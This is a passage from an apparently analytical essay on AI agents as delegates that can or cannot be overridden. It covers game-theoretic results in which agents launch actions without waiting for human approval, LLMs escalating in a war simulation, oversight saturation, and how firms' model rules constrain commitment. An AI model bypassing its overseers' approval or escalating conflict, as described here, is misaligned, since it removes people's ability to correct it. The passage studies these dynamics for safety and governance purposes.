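The paper's main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns. A different agent controls each campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either of them. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 and the payoff is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other, again with a standard deviation of 1 and a *β* of 1. Alone, each would prefer to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48. The table gives the payoffs the agents expect when neither shuts off, which would be worse for both.

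| | Second acts | Second waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **First waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents waited, they would expect payoffs of 0.39 and 0.40. But the first can get slightly more by acting, and the second then does better by acting too. The only equilibrium in which neither randomizes is for both to launch without asking. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. It can prevent this by launching its own.

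The failure doesn't depend on these agents starting close to the limit of 0.5. By the marginal contribution test, "both act" is an equilibrium if each agent expects to gain anything from just over 0.3 up to 0.5 from its own campaign and to lose the same amount from the other campaign. Agrawal and colleagues say they found similar failures with many other ways of combining the payoffs and call them "the norm", though they leave those results to a longer version of the paper.

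The failure depends on the manager making mistakes. If she always chose the best option, an agent could never do worse by waiting for her decision, whatever it believed, because she could still launch its campaign. The firm could therefore fix the problem by finding a better manager. Better judgment would not fix the cyber crisis, because the problem there is the time it takes to ask for approval.

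The general results are only indirect evidence about rival owners. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the cyber crisis is not a direct case of their general model, and they leave settings with several principals, binding commitments and agents that move in turn to future work. They expect several principals to make the problem harder. That is plausible, since the agents in the advertising firm fail to wait even though they want the same thing. But nobody has yet proved it for owners whose interests conflict.

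### Agents that may be in conflict

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, model a situation closer to a conflict of interest. Each of two agents either chooses between two actions or asks a human, who gives the right answer with some probability. They call the pair corrigible only if the game's sole equilibrium is for both agents to ask.

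In one version, the agents are unsure which of two games they are playing, but in each game every agent has an action that is best whatever the other does. Both agents are then more willing to ask the human when the human is more reliable. In another version, the agents may be playing a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each agent's best action depends on the other's. Over part of the range of human reliability, an agent in this version asks less often as the human becomes more reliable, probably because the agents randomize. In an equilibrium where agents randomize, how often one agent asks depends on what keeps the other indifferent between its options, rather than on how useful the human's answer would be.

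When agents might be in conflict, improving the overseer can make them defer less. But Dable-Heath and colleagues found a range of beliefs for which both agents always ask the overseer, and they suggest that designers could aim for that range.

They also model an attacker and a defender, as in network security, where only the defender can ask a human for help. If the human is perfectly reliable and the defender is at all unsure about the payoffs, the defender has a reason to ask. If the human answers at random, the defender gains nothing by asking.

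This result looks encouraging for an owner who wants to keep her override when facing an opponent, but the model makes asking the human unusually attractive. The human sees the attacker's move before she answers, asking takes no time, and the attacker doesn't know she is there. An attacker that knew about her could plan for her answer, as the rival does in the game of chicken, or strike before she answered.

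### Trust and commitment between AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". For example, an AI system could commit to erasing private information, whereas a person cannot reliably forget a secret. But the same ability helps extortionists, because ransomware works better if victims are sure that paying will restore their data.

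Hammond and colleagues write in their survey that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people more reason to delegate to AI agents. They treat this as a danger and warn of mistaken commitments, commitment races, and networks in which a few agents' commitments trigger many others. They recommend keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions and restricting the kinds of commitment that AI agents may make. They don't estimate how strong the incentive to remove an override is, and their survey is not fully independent support for the off-switch paper, because Lewis Hammond worked on both.

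It also suggests why governments in a cyber crisis might expect the worst of each other. Hammond and colleagues think AI agents may attract little trust by default, because their owners can easily create and delete them and the agents may be able to hide what they do. They describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models controlled eight simulated countries. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even though peaceful options were available. A government that took this seriously might put the chance that a rival's agent will wait for approval at less than 1/3. That evidence is weak, because off-the-shelf models in a simulation may behave quite differently from a system that a government has built to ask for approval.

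Similar agents might find it easier to trust each other. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice. In the cyber crisis, both agents would then get 6 if they wait and 3 if they don't, so both should wait. But rival governments would be reluctant to reveal which model they use and what instructions they have given it.

A government might try to keep its veto by approving actions faster. This reduces what a rival can gain from the delay, but it also leaves people less time to notice that the agent is wrong. Hammond and colleagues cite a case from the Iraq War in 2003, when the operators of an automated American missile defense system had one minute to override it and decided to trust it. The system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board.

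### When approval lapses without a rival

Owners may also stop approving their agents' actions for reasons unrelated to competition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that people cannot approve every step as agents take longer and more complex series of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, based on how risky and reversible the action is, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents work faster than people can check them and repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex.

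*The Oversight Game* (2025) models this kind of problem with one agent, which decides whether to act or ask, and one human, who decides whether to trust it or check. Even without a rival, oversight can lapse because human attention is scarce and people may come to trust the agent too much.

A firm may drop its approval step without any strategic purpose, but its competitors still have to respond to what its agent does. In the cyber crisis, the best response to an agent that doesn't wait for approval is to act, even if its owner stopped requiring approval only because her staff could not keep up.

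## Making commitments believable while keeping correction

AI agents might make better treaty partners than people, because another party may be able to inspect how they will decide. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that corrigibility would take away much of this advantage. If humans keep ultimate control, they can override any agreement their AI makes. Another AI then has no reason to trust the agreement more than it trusts the humans behind it.

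The supplier who ships on credit has this problem. Suppose the principal's AI would always pay if left alone, but the supplier thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the principal will order it not to. Shipping then brings him 0.75 on average, less than the 1 he gets by keeping his goods, so he would refuse even if the AI were more honest.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Dai had treated two separate problems as one, how to delegate to an AI and how to make a binding agreement. If people can bind themselves by any means, the principal can commit herself first and then delegate to a corrigible AI. For example, she could sign a contract that a court will enforce. Her AI would still obey an order to withhold payment, but she would no longer want to give that order.

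This reply works only if there is some other way to bind the human. Two companies in the same country usually have one, but two governments often don't, and no court will help a principal carry out a threat to collide. Even where courts work well, Christiano's solution gives the principal only the credibility she already had, whereas Dai was asking about agreements that people cannot make today. Christiano also accepted that an AI enforcing a treaty between two parties could not be corrigible by either of them, and he found this somewhat frightening.

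Several arrangements fall between letting the principal override the agent at will and never letting her override it. They differ in which errors she can still correct and how much credibility she loses.

### Escrow and short commitments

With escrow, the principal puts the payment into a separate account or a simple program, which she cannot open until it receives proof of delivery and releases the money. Her AI agent no longer controls the payment, so she can still correct the agent in everything else, and can retrain it or switch it off at any time. But she cannot fix a mistake in the release condition, or recover the money if someone forges the proof of delivery.

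Escrow makes a principal's promise about the deposited assets highly credible, but it doesn't help with promises she can't fund in advance, such as those that depend on next year's profits or her future restraint. A partial deposit may still be enough. In the credit example, she gains 2 by not paying, so a deposit she forfeits if she doesn't pay needs to be worth only a little more than 2.

A principal can also back a threat with a deposit that she forfeits if she yields, as Schelling's house buyer would have forfeited his bet. But a sealed program that carried out the threat itself would be another irrevocable delegate.

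The principal can also make her agent impossible to stop only while it completes one step, such as a purchase. If an agent she cannot stop has a 0.1% chance of a serious error each day, the chance during a one-hour step is about one in 24,000, and she can correct the agent at any other time. However, the effects of an error may last much longer than the step, since an agent can send money to the wrong account in a second.

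A short commitment convinces only someone who has to decide before it ends. If a buyer's agent cannot raise its offer for an hour, the seller can wait until the hour is over and then ask for more. The buyer needs the sale to have a deadline within that hour that she doesn't control, such as the close of an auction.

Promises work better for short commitments, where the parties can divide a large deal into small ones. A supplier who ships a tenth of the order at a time, and waits for each payment before sending more, never has more than a tenth at risk. He still has to trust the buyer somewhat, but much less than if he shipped everything at once.

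### Overrides that need someone else's agreement

An override that requires the supplier's consent would let the principal stop a payment to the wrong account. But if her agent were overpaying the supplier, he might refuse to consent, or ask for a share of the money in return.

Consent also becomes harder to get as the number of parties grows. If each of 20 parties would agree to a sensible correction 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 would agree only 36% of the time.

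A consent rule protects promises but does almost nothing to make threats believable. In the game of chicken, once the rival has held course, a collision gives both sides 0, while releasing the delegate gives the principal 1 and the rival 5. Both sides then want to release it, so the rival can hold course from the start and wait for the principal to ask for his consent.

The parties may also agree to leave an error in place if it hurts only other people. When two firms' agents have settled on high prices, both owners may be content while their customers pay too much. To protect the customers, someone outside the agreement would need the power to override the agents.

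Christiano suggested that an AI enforcing a treaty could be open to correction by a judiciary. This could work even if the judges were too slow and expensive to enforce every clause themselves, because the AI would do that and they would step in only when it went wrong. As he acknowledged, somebody still has to set up a judiciary that both sides trust, and the same questions about control arise there.

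Suppose a court approves 90% of genuine corrections and 10% of false ones. The rival in chicken would still yield, since the court rejects 90% of false claims and anything above 80% is enough. Only a tenth of the delegate's errors go uncorrected. If the principal still gets 5 when the court corrects an error, she can tolerate about ten times the error rate she could with no override. For an error that loses her 1,000, the limit rises from 0.33% to 3.3%.

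These figures assume that the court acts before the damage happens. If the court can't act that quickly, it could let the principal pause the delegate at once and then decide whether the pause was justified. A pause delays a payment by a few days, which a supplier can usually accept. But it can ruin a threat, because the rival may need only a few days without opposition to take what he wants.

A real court might also refuse this role. Courts in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, generally won't enforce a penalty that is far out of proportion to the interest it protects, and none will protect an agent built for extortion. When the parties are states, there may be no court that both would obey.

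### Agents that must obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that the proposal would give agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. The agent would follow its principal's orders, but *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for governments to verify that agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before trusting them with government power.

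O'Keefe has applied the idea to agreements between AI companies. Suppose two companies agree to share their future profits and meet common safety standards, so that neither has to race. Each may fear that the other's agent will cheat, perhaps by creating a second agent that secretly earns money and sends it straight to the shareholders. The companies could agree to use only law-following agents, tell those agents to treat the agreement as binding, and let a neutral inspector examine the agents. O'Keefe thought this would probably not be foolproof but would give both companies much more assurance.

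The owner of a law-following agent can still retrain it, redirect it or switch it off, as long as she does so lawfully. She gives up only the power to make it break the law. Her promises are then only as credible as the law that backs them, so they are sometimes less credible than they seem. Many legal systems let a party break a contract and pay compensation, so the agent might pay instead of delivering the promised goods. A government can change the law that binds its own agents. An owner might also deceive her agent about which country's law applies.

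Law-following agents would weaken many threats, because the law forbids extortion. The law also doesn't require a buyer to walk away from a house priced at $16,001, so an agent's respect for the law doesn't make an ordinary bargaining threat more believable. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only a first step.

### Overrides with a known price

The economist Susanne Lohmann (1992) studied how a government can bind its central bank and still respond to emergencies. A government that has promised low inflation is later tempted to allow more, because unexpected inflation can raise employment for a while. Workers foresee this and demand higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The government can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but that banker will then do too little in a severe recession.

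In Lohmann's model, the government can dismiss the central banker but suffers a loss if it does. Small disagreements don't justify that loss, so he holds firm in ordinary times. In an extreme case the government would accept the loss, and because he knows this, he gives way before it dismisses him.

Charging the principal a price to override her delegate can similarly deter her from changing her mind while still letting her correct errors, if correcting an error is worth much more to her than changing her mind. In chicken, a price of 2 is enough to stop her from calling off her delegate during a collision. But if the delegate is about to make an error that would lose her 100, she will pay 2 to stop it.

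The table compares her expected payoffs at a 1% chance of error. It assumes that she notices the error in time and that stopping the delegate leaves her with 1 minus the price of the override.

| Arrangement | Error costs 100 | Error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| No override | 3.95 | −5.05 |
| Override that costs 2 | 4.94 | 4.94 |

The priced override does best in both columns, but only if a collision is mild compared with an error. If a collision gave her −95 instead of 0, overriding the delegate would improve her payoff by 96, so the price would have to be above 96 to make the threat credible. She would then leave smaller errors uncorrected. For nuclear threats, no price is likely to work, because both a collision and an error could kill millions of people.

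Promises are easier to make believable. The principal gains 2 by breaking her promise to the supplier, so a charge slightly above 2 for overriding the agent is enough to make her keep it. She can still override the agent to stop a fraudulent payment that would cost her 50.

*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) shows a serious weakness in this approach. It models a government that has fixed its exchange rate but can change it if it accepts some political damage. Workers agree on wages before they know what the government will do. If they expect it to devalue the currency, they demand higher wages, firms hire fewer people, and the government has a stronger reason to devalue.

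The same political cost can therefore lead to very different results. In a good equilibrium, workers expect few devaluations and the government devalues only in emergencies. In a bad one, workers expect many, and the country does far worse than if it had fixed the rate irrevocably. The damage can occur even in periods when the government doesn't devalue, because wages are already too high. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy, where unemployment was 12% in 1989.

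An AI delegate that faces many people could have the same problem. Suppose it refuses to lower a price for ten buyers, standing firm costs its owner 1 for each buyer who holds out, and overriding the delegate costs her 5. If the buyers expect her to stand firm, none of them holds out. If they all expect her to give in, they all hold out, and she overrides the delegate because standing firm would cost her 10. To rule this out, overriding would have to cost more than 10, and she would then leave any error costing less than 10 uncorrected.

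Who pays for an override also matters. Obstfeld argues that the cost must fall on the policymaker rather than on society, giving the example of a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget. By the same reasoning, a fine on a company may do little to restrain a manager who decides whether to use the override but doesn't own the company. The recipient matters too, since a rival who receives the fine has a reason to provoke an override, and a friend of the principal might quietly return the money.

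### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling proposed that a party could threaten a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. The principal might build a delegate that, if the rival holds, causes a collision with probability *r* and otherwise yields. If a collision gives each side −95, the rival expects 5 − 100*r* from holding, so he yields if *r* is above 4%.

A threat that only risks a collision makes mistakes much less harmful. Suppose the rival holds because he never received the demand. A delegate that is certain to collide gives the principal a payoff of −95, while one that collides 5% of the time gives her −3.8 on average. If such misunderstandings happen once in a hundred confrontations, her expected payoff is 4.0 with the certain threat and 4.91 with the risky one.

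She still can't correct an error in the 5% of cases where the delegate does collide. If she could, she would stop every collision, and the risk would be zero. The smaller threat also has to be more credible. The rival will yield to a certain collision if he thinks there is more than a 4% chance that she has no override. With a collision risk of 5%, he will yield only if he thinks that chance is more than 80%. In the original game of chicken, where a collision gives him 0, the risk must be above 80% to make him yield, so the method helps her little.

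A principal has less reason to randomize a promise, because keeping it is seldom a disaster. She could offer the supplier a lottery that pays him half the time, but that would mainly be a way of paying him less.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The parties can make the conflict itself less harmful, instead of making threats less likely to end in harm. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* describes two countries that want to annex the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or leave it to the other. If both send armies to demand it, they fight a devastating war, but if both send only their leaders, their demands still conflict and nobody fights. Neither country can safely be the only one to leave its army at home, because the other would invade.

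The countries could give their commissions matching instructions to leave the army at home and treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions would then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices, but the result would be a harmless clash where it would have been a war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other's matches it, as with the programs that read each other's code.

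Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement, which means it is certain to leave every party at least as well off as the default would. The countries need to assume only that their delegates never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that the delegates play two games with the same structure in the same way. The countries don't need to know how likely war was. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) extends the study to players who do hold beliefs about such probabilities.

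To see what happens to the override, suppose an armed clash in chicken still gives each side 0, but an unarmed clash gives each side 2. The other payoffs stay the same.

| Arrangement | Each side's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Armed conflict, with both sides choosing at random | 5/3 |
| Unarmed conflict, with delegates that treat a clash as worth 0 | 23/9 |
| Unarmed conflict, with principals who can override their delegates | 2 |

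In the second row, the delegates still hold two times in three, so they clash in 4/9 of plays, but each clash now brings 2. In the third row, each principal knows that a clash is worth 2, more than the 1 she gets by yielding, so she orders her delegate to hold whatever the rival does, and both sides clash every time. The third row also assumes that neither principal can bring her army back, and the arrangement fails if she can.

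A safe Pareto improvement still requires commitment, but it reduces the damage if a bound delegate makes a mistake, since a mistaken clash no longer starts a war. The principals can keep every other power over their delegates.

The agreement may be easier to check if each side has to prove only what its delegate did. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that the other party can verify after the game. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. A country can see whether its neighbor sent an army without reading the instructions the neighbor gave its commission, but by then the invasion may have succeeded.

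Sometimes only one side has to commit. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots choose between two projects and share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot always does better by trying to steal the resource, so the second has to guard it, which slows both robots down. The player who controls the first robot can forbid it to steal and adjust its goals so that its preferences between the projects don't change. The second robot can then stop guarding the resource, and both players gain.

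If only one player can commit, she might prefer to demand the outcome that suits her best. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other player may retaliate if a commitment forces an unfair result on him, as people often do in ultimatum games. He has no such reason to resist a change that leaves him no worse off.

### Testing the idea in language models

A surrogate goal is a kind of safe Pareto improvement for a principal who expects to be threatened. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob's company leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if the agent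 refuses, Bob is not harmed even if she carries out the threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such an instruction. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained the surrogate goal and asked the model to adopt it.
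- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to answer the two kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step program asked the model to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and then respond to the translation in a fresh conversation.
- A variant of this program used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step program did about equally well, and both did much better than the prompt. The three-step program had the fewest side effects in other situations, because the model handles a request as usual when it detects no surrogate threat. The last step does not show the model that the original threat was to burn money, which could otherwise lead it to treat the threat as harmless.

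Bob does know, and he would want to override his agent when Alice threatens to burn her money, since he loses nothing if she does it. If she expects this, she will go back to threatening him with advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that a surrogate goal works only if the person making the threat believes it. Bob might meet this condition by locking only the short program that translates threats, while keeping the power to retrain or stop the model. But their experiments tested how agents respond to threats, not whether the people making them would believe the agents, and the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, a much older model than those now in use.

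### Banning irrevocable delegates

A government, or several acting together, could also ban everyone from deploying agents that cannot be overridden. In the game of chicken where each side can secretly bind its delegate beforehand, an effective ban would leave each side about half a point better off and cut collisions from 62% of plays to 44%. A principal who would otherwise be the only one able to bind her delegate would be worse off under the ban.

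The ban would also prevent useful promises, such as the unstoppable payment that persuades the supplier to ship. Each side gains 2 from that deal, so losing it would cancel the ban's benefit from about four confrontations. These payoffs are invented, but they suggest that a ban should still allow escrow and other ways of making promises binding.

A more selective law could require every delegate to stop when its principal and the party it is acting against both ask it to. Both parties to a collision would ask, so the law would remove most threats. It would leave promises intact, because the recipient of a promise would refuse to release the delegate.

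But a principal can turn a threat into a promise by promising a third party that the threat will be carried out. A state might promise an ally that its delegate will retaliate against any attacker. The attacker would happily release the delegate from that commitment, but the ally would not. The law would have to decide whose consent is needed for release, and people could reasonably disagree when the alliance deters war.

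Either kind of law would need inspection, because each principal would gain by being the only one to break it. A principal who binds her delegate while her rival remains free gains 10/3. To deter her, the punishment must therefore reduce her payoff by more than 6.7 if the chance of punishment is 1/2, and by more than 33 if the chance is 1/10.

Inspectors could get help from the rival a principal wants to threaten, because she has to convince him that she has no override, and he can then report her. He has a strong reason to do so if the authorities can still stop the delegate. If they can't, a report won't save him, and he may be too afraid to make one. A principal who binds her delegate for some other reason, such as saving money on supervisors, doesn't need to tell anyone.

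An owner can also show that an override exists more easily than she can prove that none does, because she can stop her agent in front of an inspector. But this demonstration proves only that she could override that agent on that day. She could destroy the keys afterwards or run a second copy elsewhere, so inspectors would have to return unannounced and keep track of copies.

### What current rules require

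No general rule bans irrevocable delegates, but some rules require overrides in particular fields. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar means.

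These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Many agents that negotiate prices would fall in neither group. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, where the case for an irrevocable threat may be strongest.

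The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase doesn't require a person to approve each attack or be able to cancel it. The directive also says that a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area should stop or request operator input before continuing. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Some nuclear states have separately pledged to keep humans in control.

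AI developers also set rules for how their models respond to correction. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them not to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown. It requires every grant of autonomy to include a timer, after which the model must stop until someone confirms a new grant. A model that delegates work must make sure that its sub-agents obey requests to stop, so an owner can't avoid the rule by having her agent create another.

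These rules limit what a user can commit to through instructions alone. If she tells her agent never to pay more than $16,000 and later tells it to pay $17,000, the later message replaces the earlier one. A seller who knows this should ignore the first instruction.

A user might get around this by hiring a negotiation company that builds its agent on an OpenAI model. The Model Spec ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, so the company could set a limit that she can't change. The company can't remove the timer, though, because OpenAI ranks the timer rule above any developer's instructions. The seller would also have to believe that the company won't relent and that the user won't dismiss the agent and buy the house herself.

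Anthropic published new rules for its Claude models in January 2026. Fortune (2026) described them as a layered system that puts broad safety first. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should not undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, such as by telling it to stop, even if Claude is confident that continuing would be right.

Anthropic distinguishes such oversight from doing whatever an individual user says. Claude may therefore refuse a user's request, but a user can't rely on it to resist a legitimate order to stop. The document also ranks ethics above helpfulness, so a delegate built on Claude might refuse to carry out a harmful threat even if its principal still wanted it to. A rival who expected that refusal could discount the threat without expecting the principal to change her mind.

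Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies admit that the models don't always behave that way. Anthropic's document also covers only its general-access models, and Anthropic says that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Neither document binds a principal who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. She could train it to ignore her and then give up her access to it, but she would still have to prove to her rival that she had done both.
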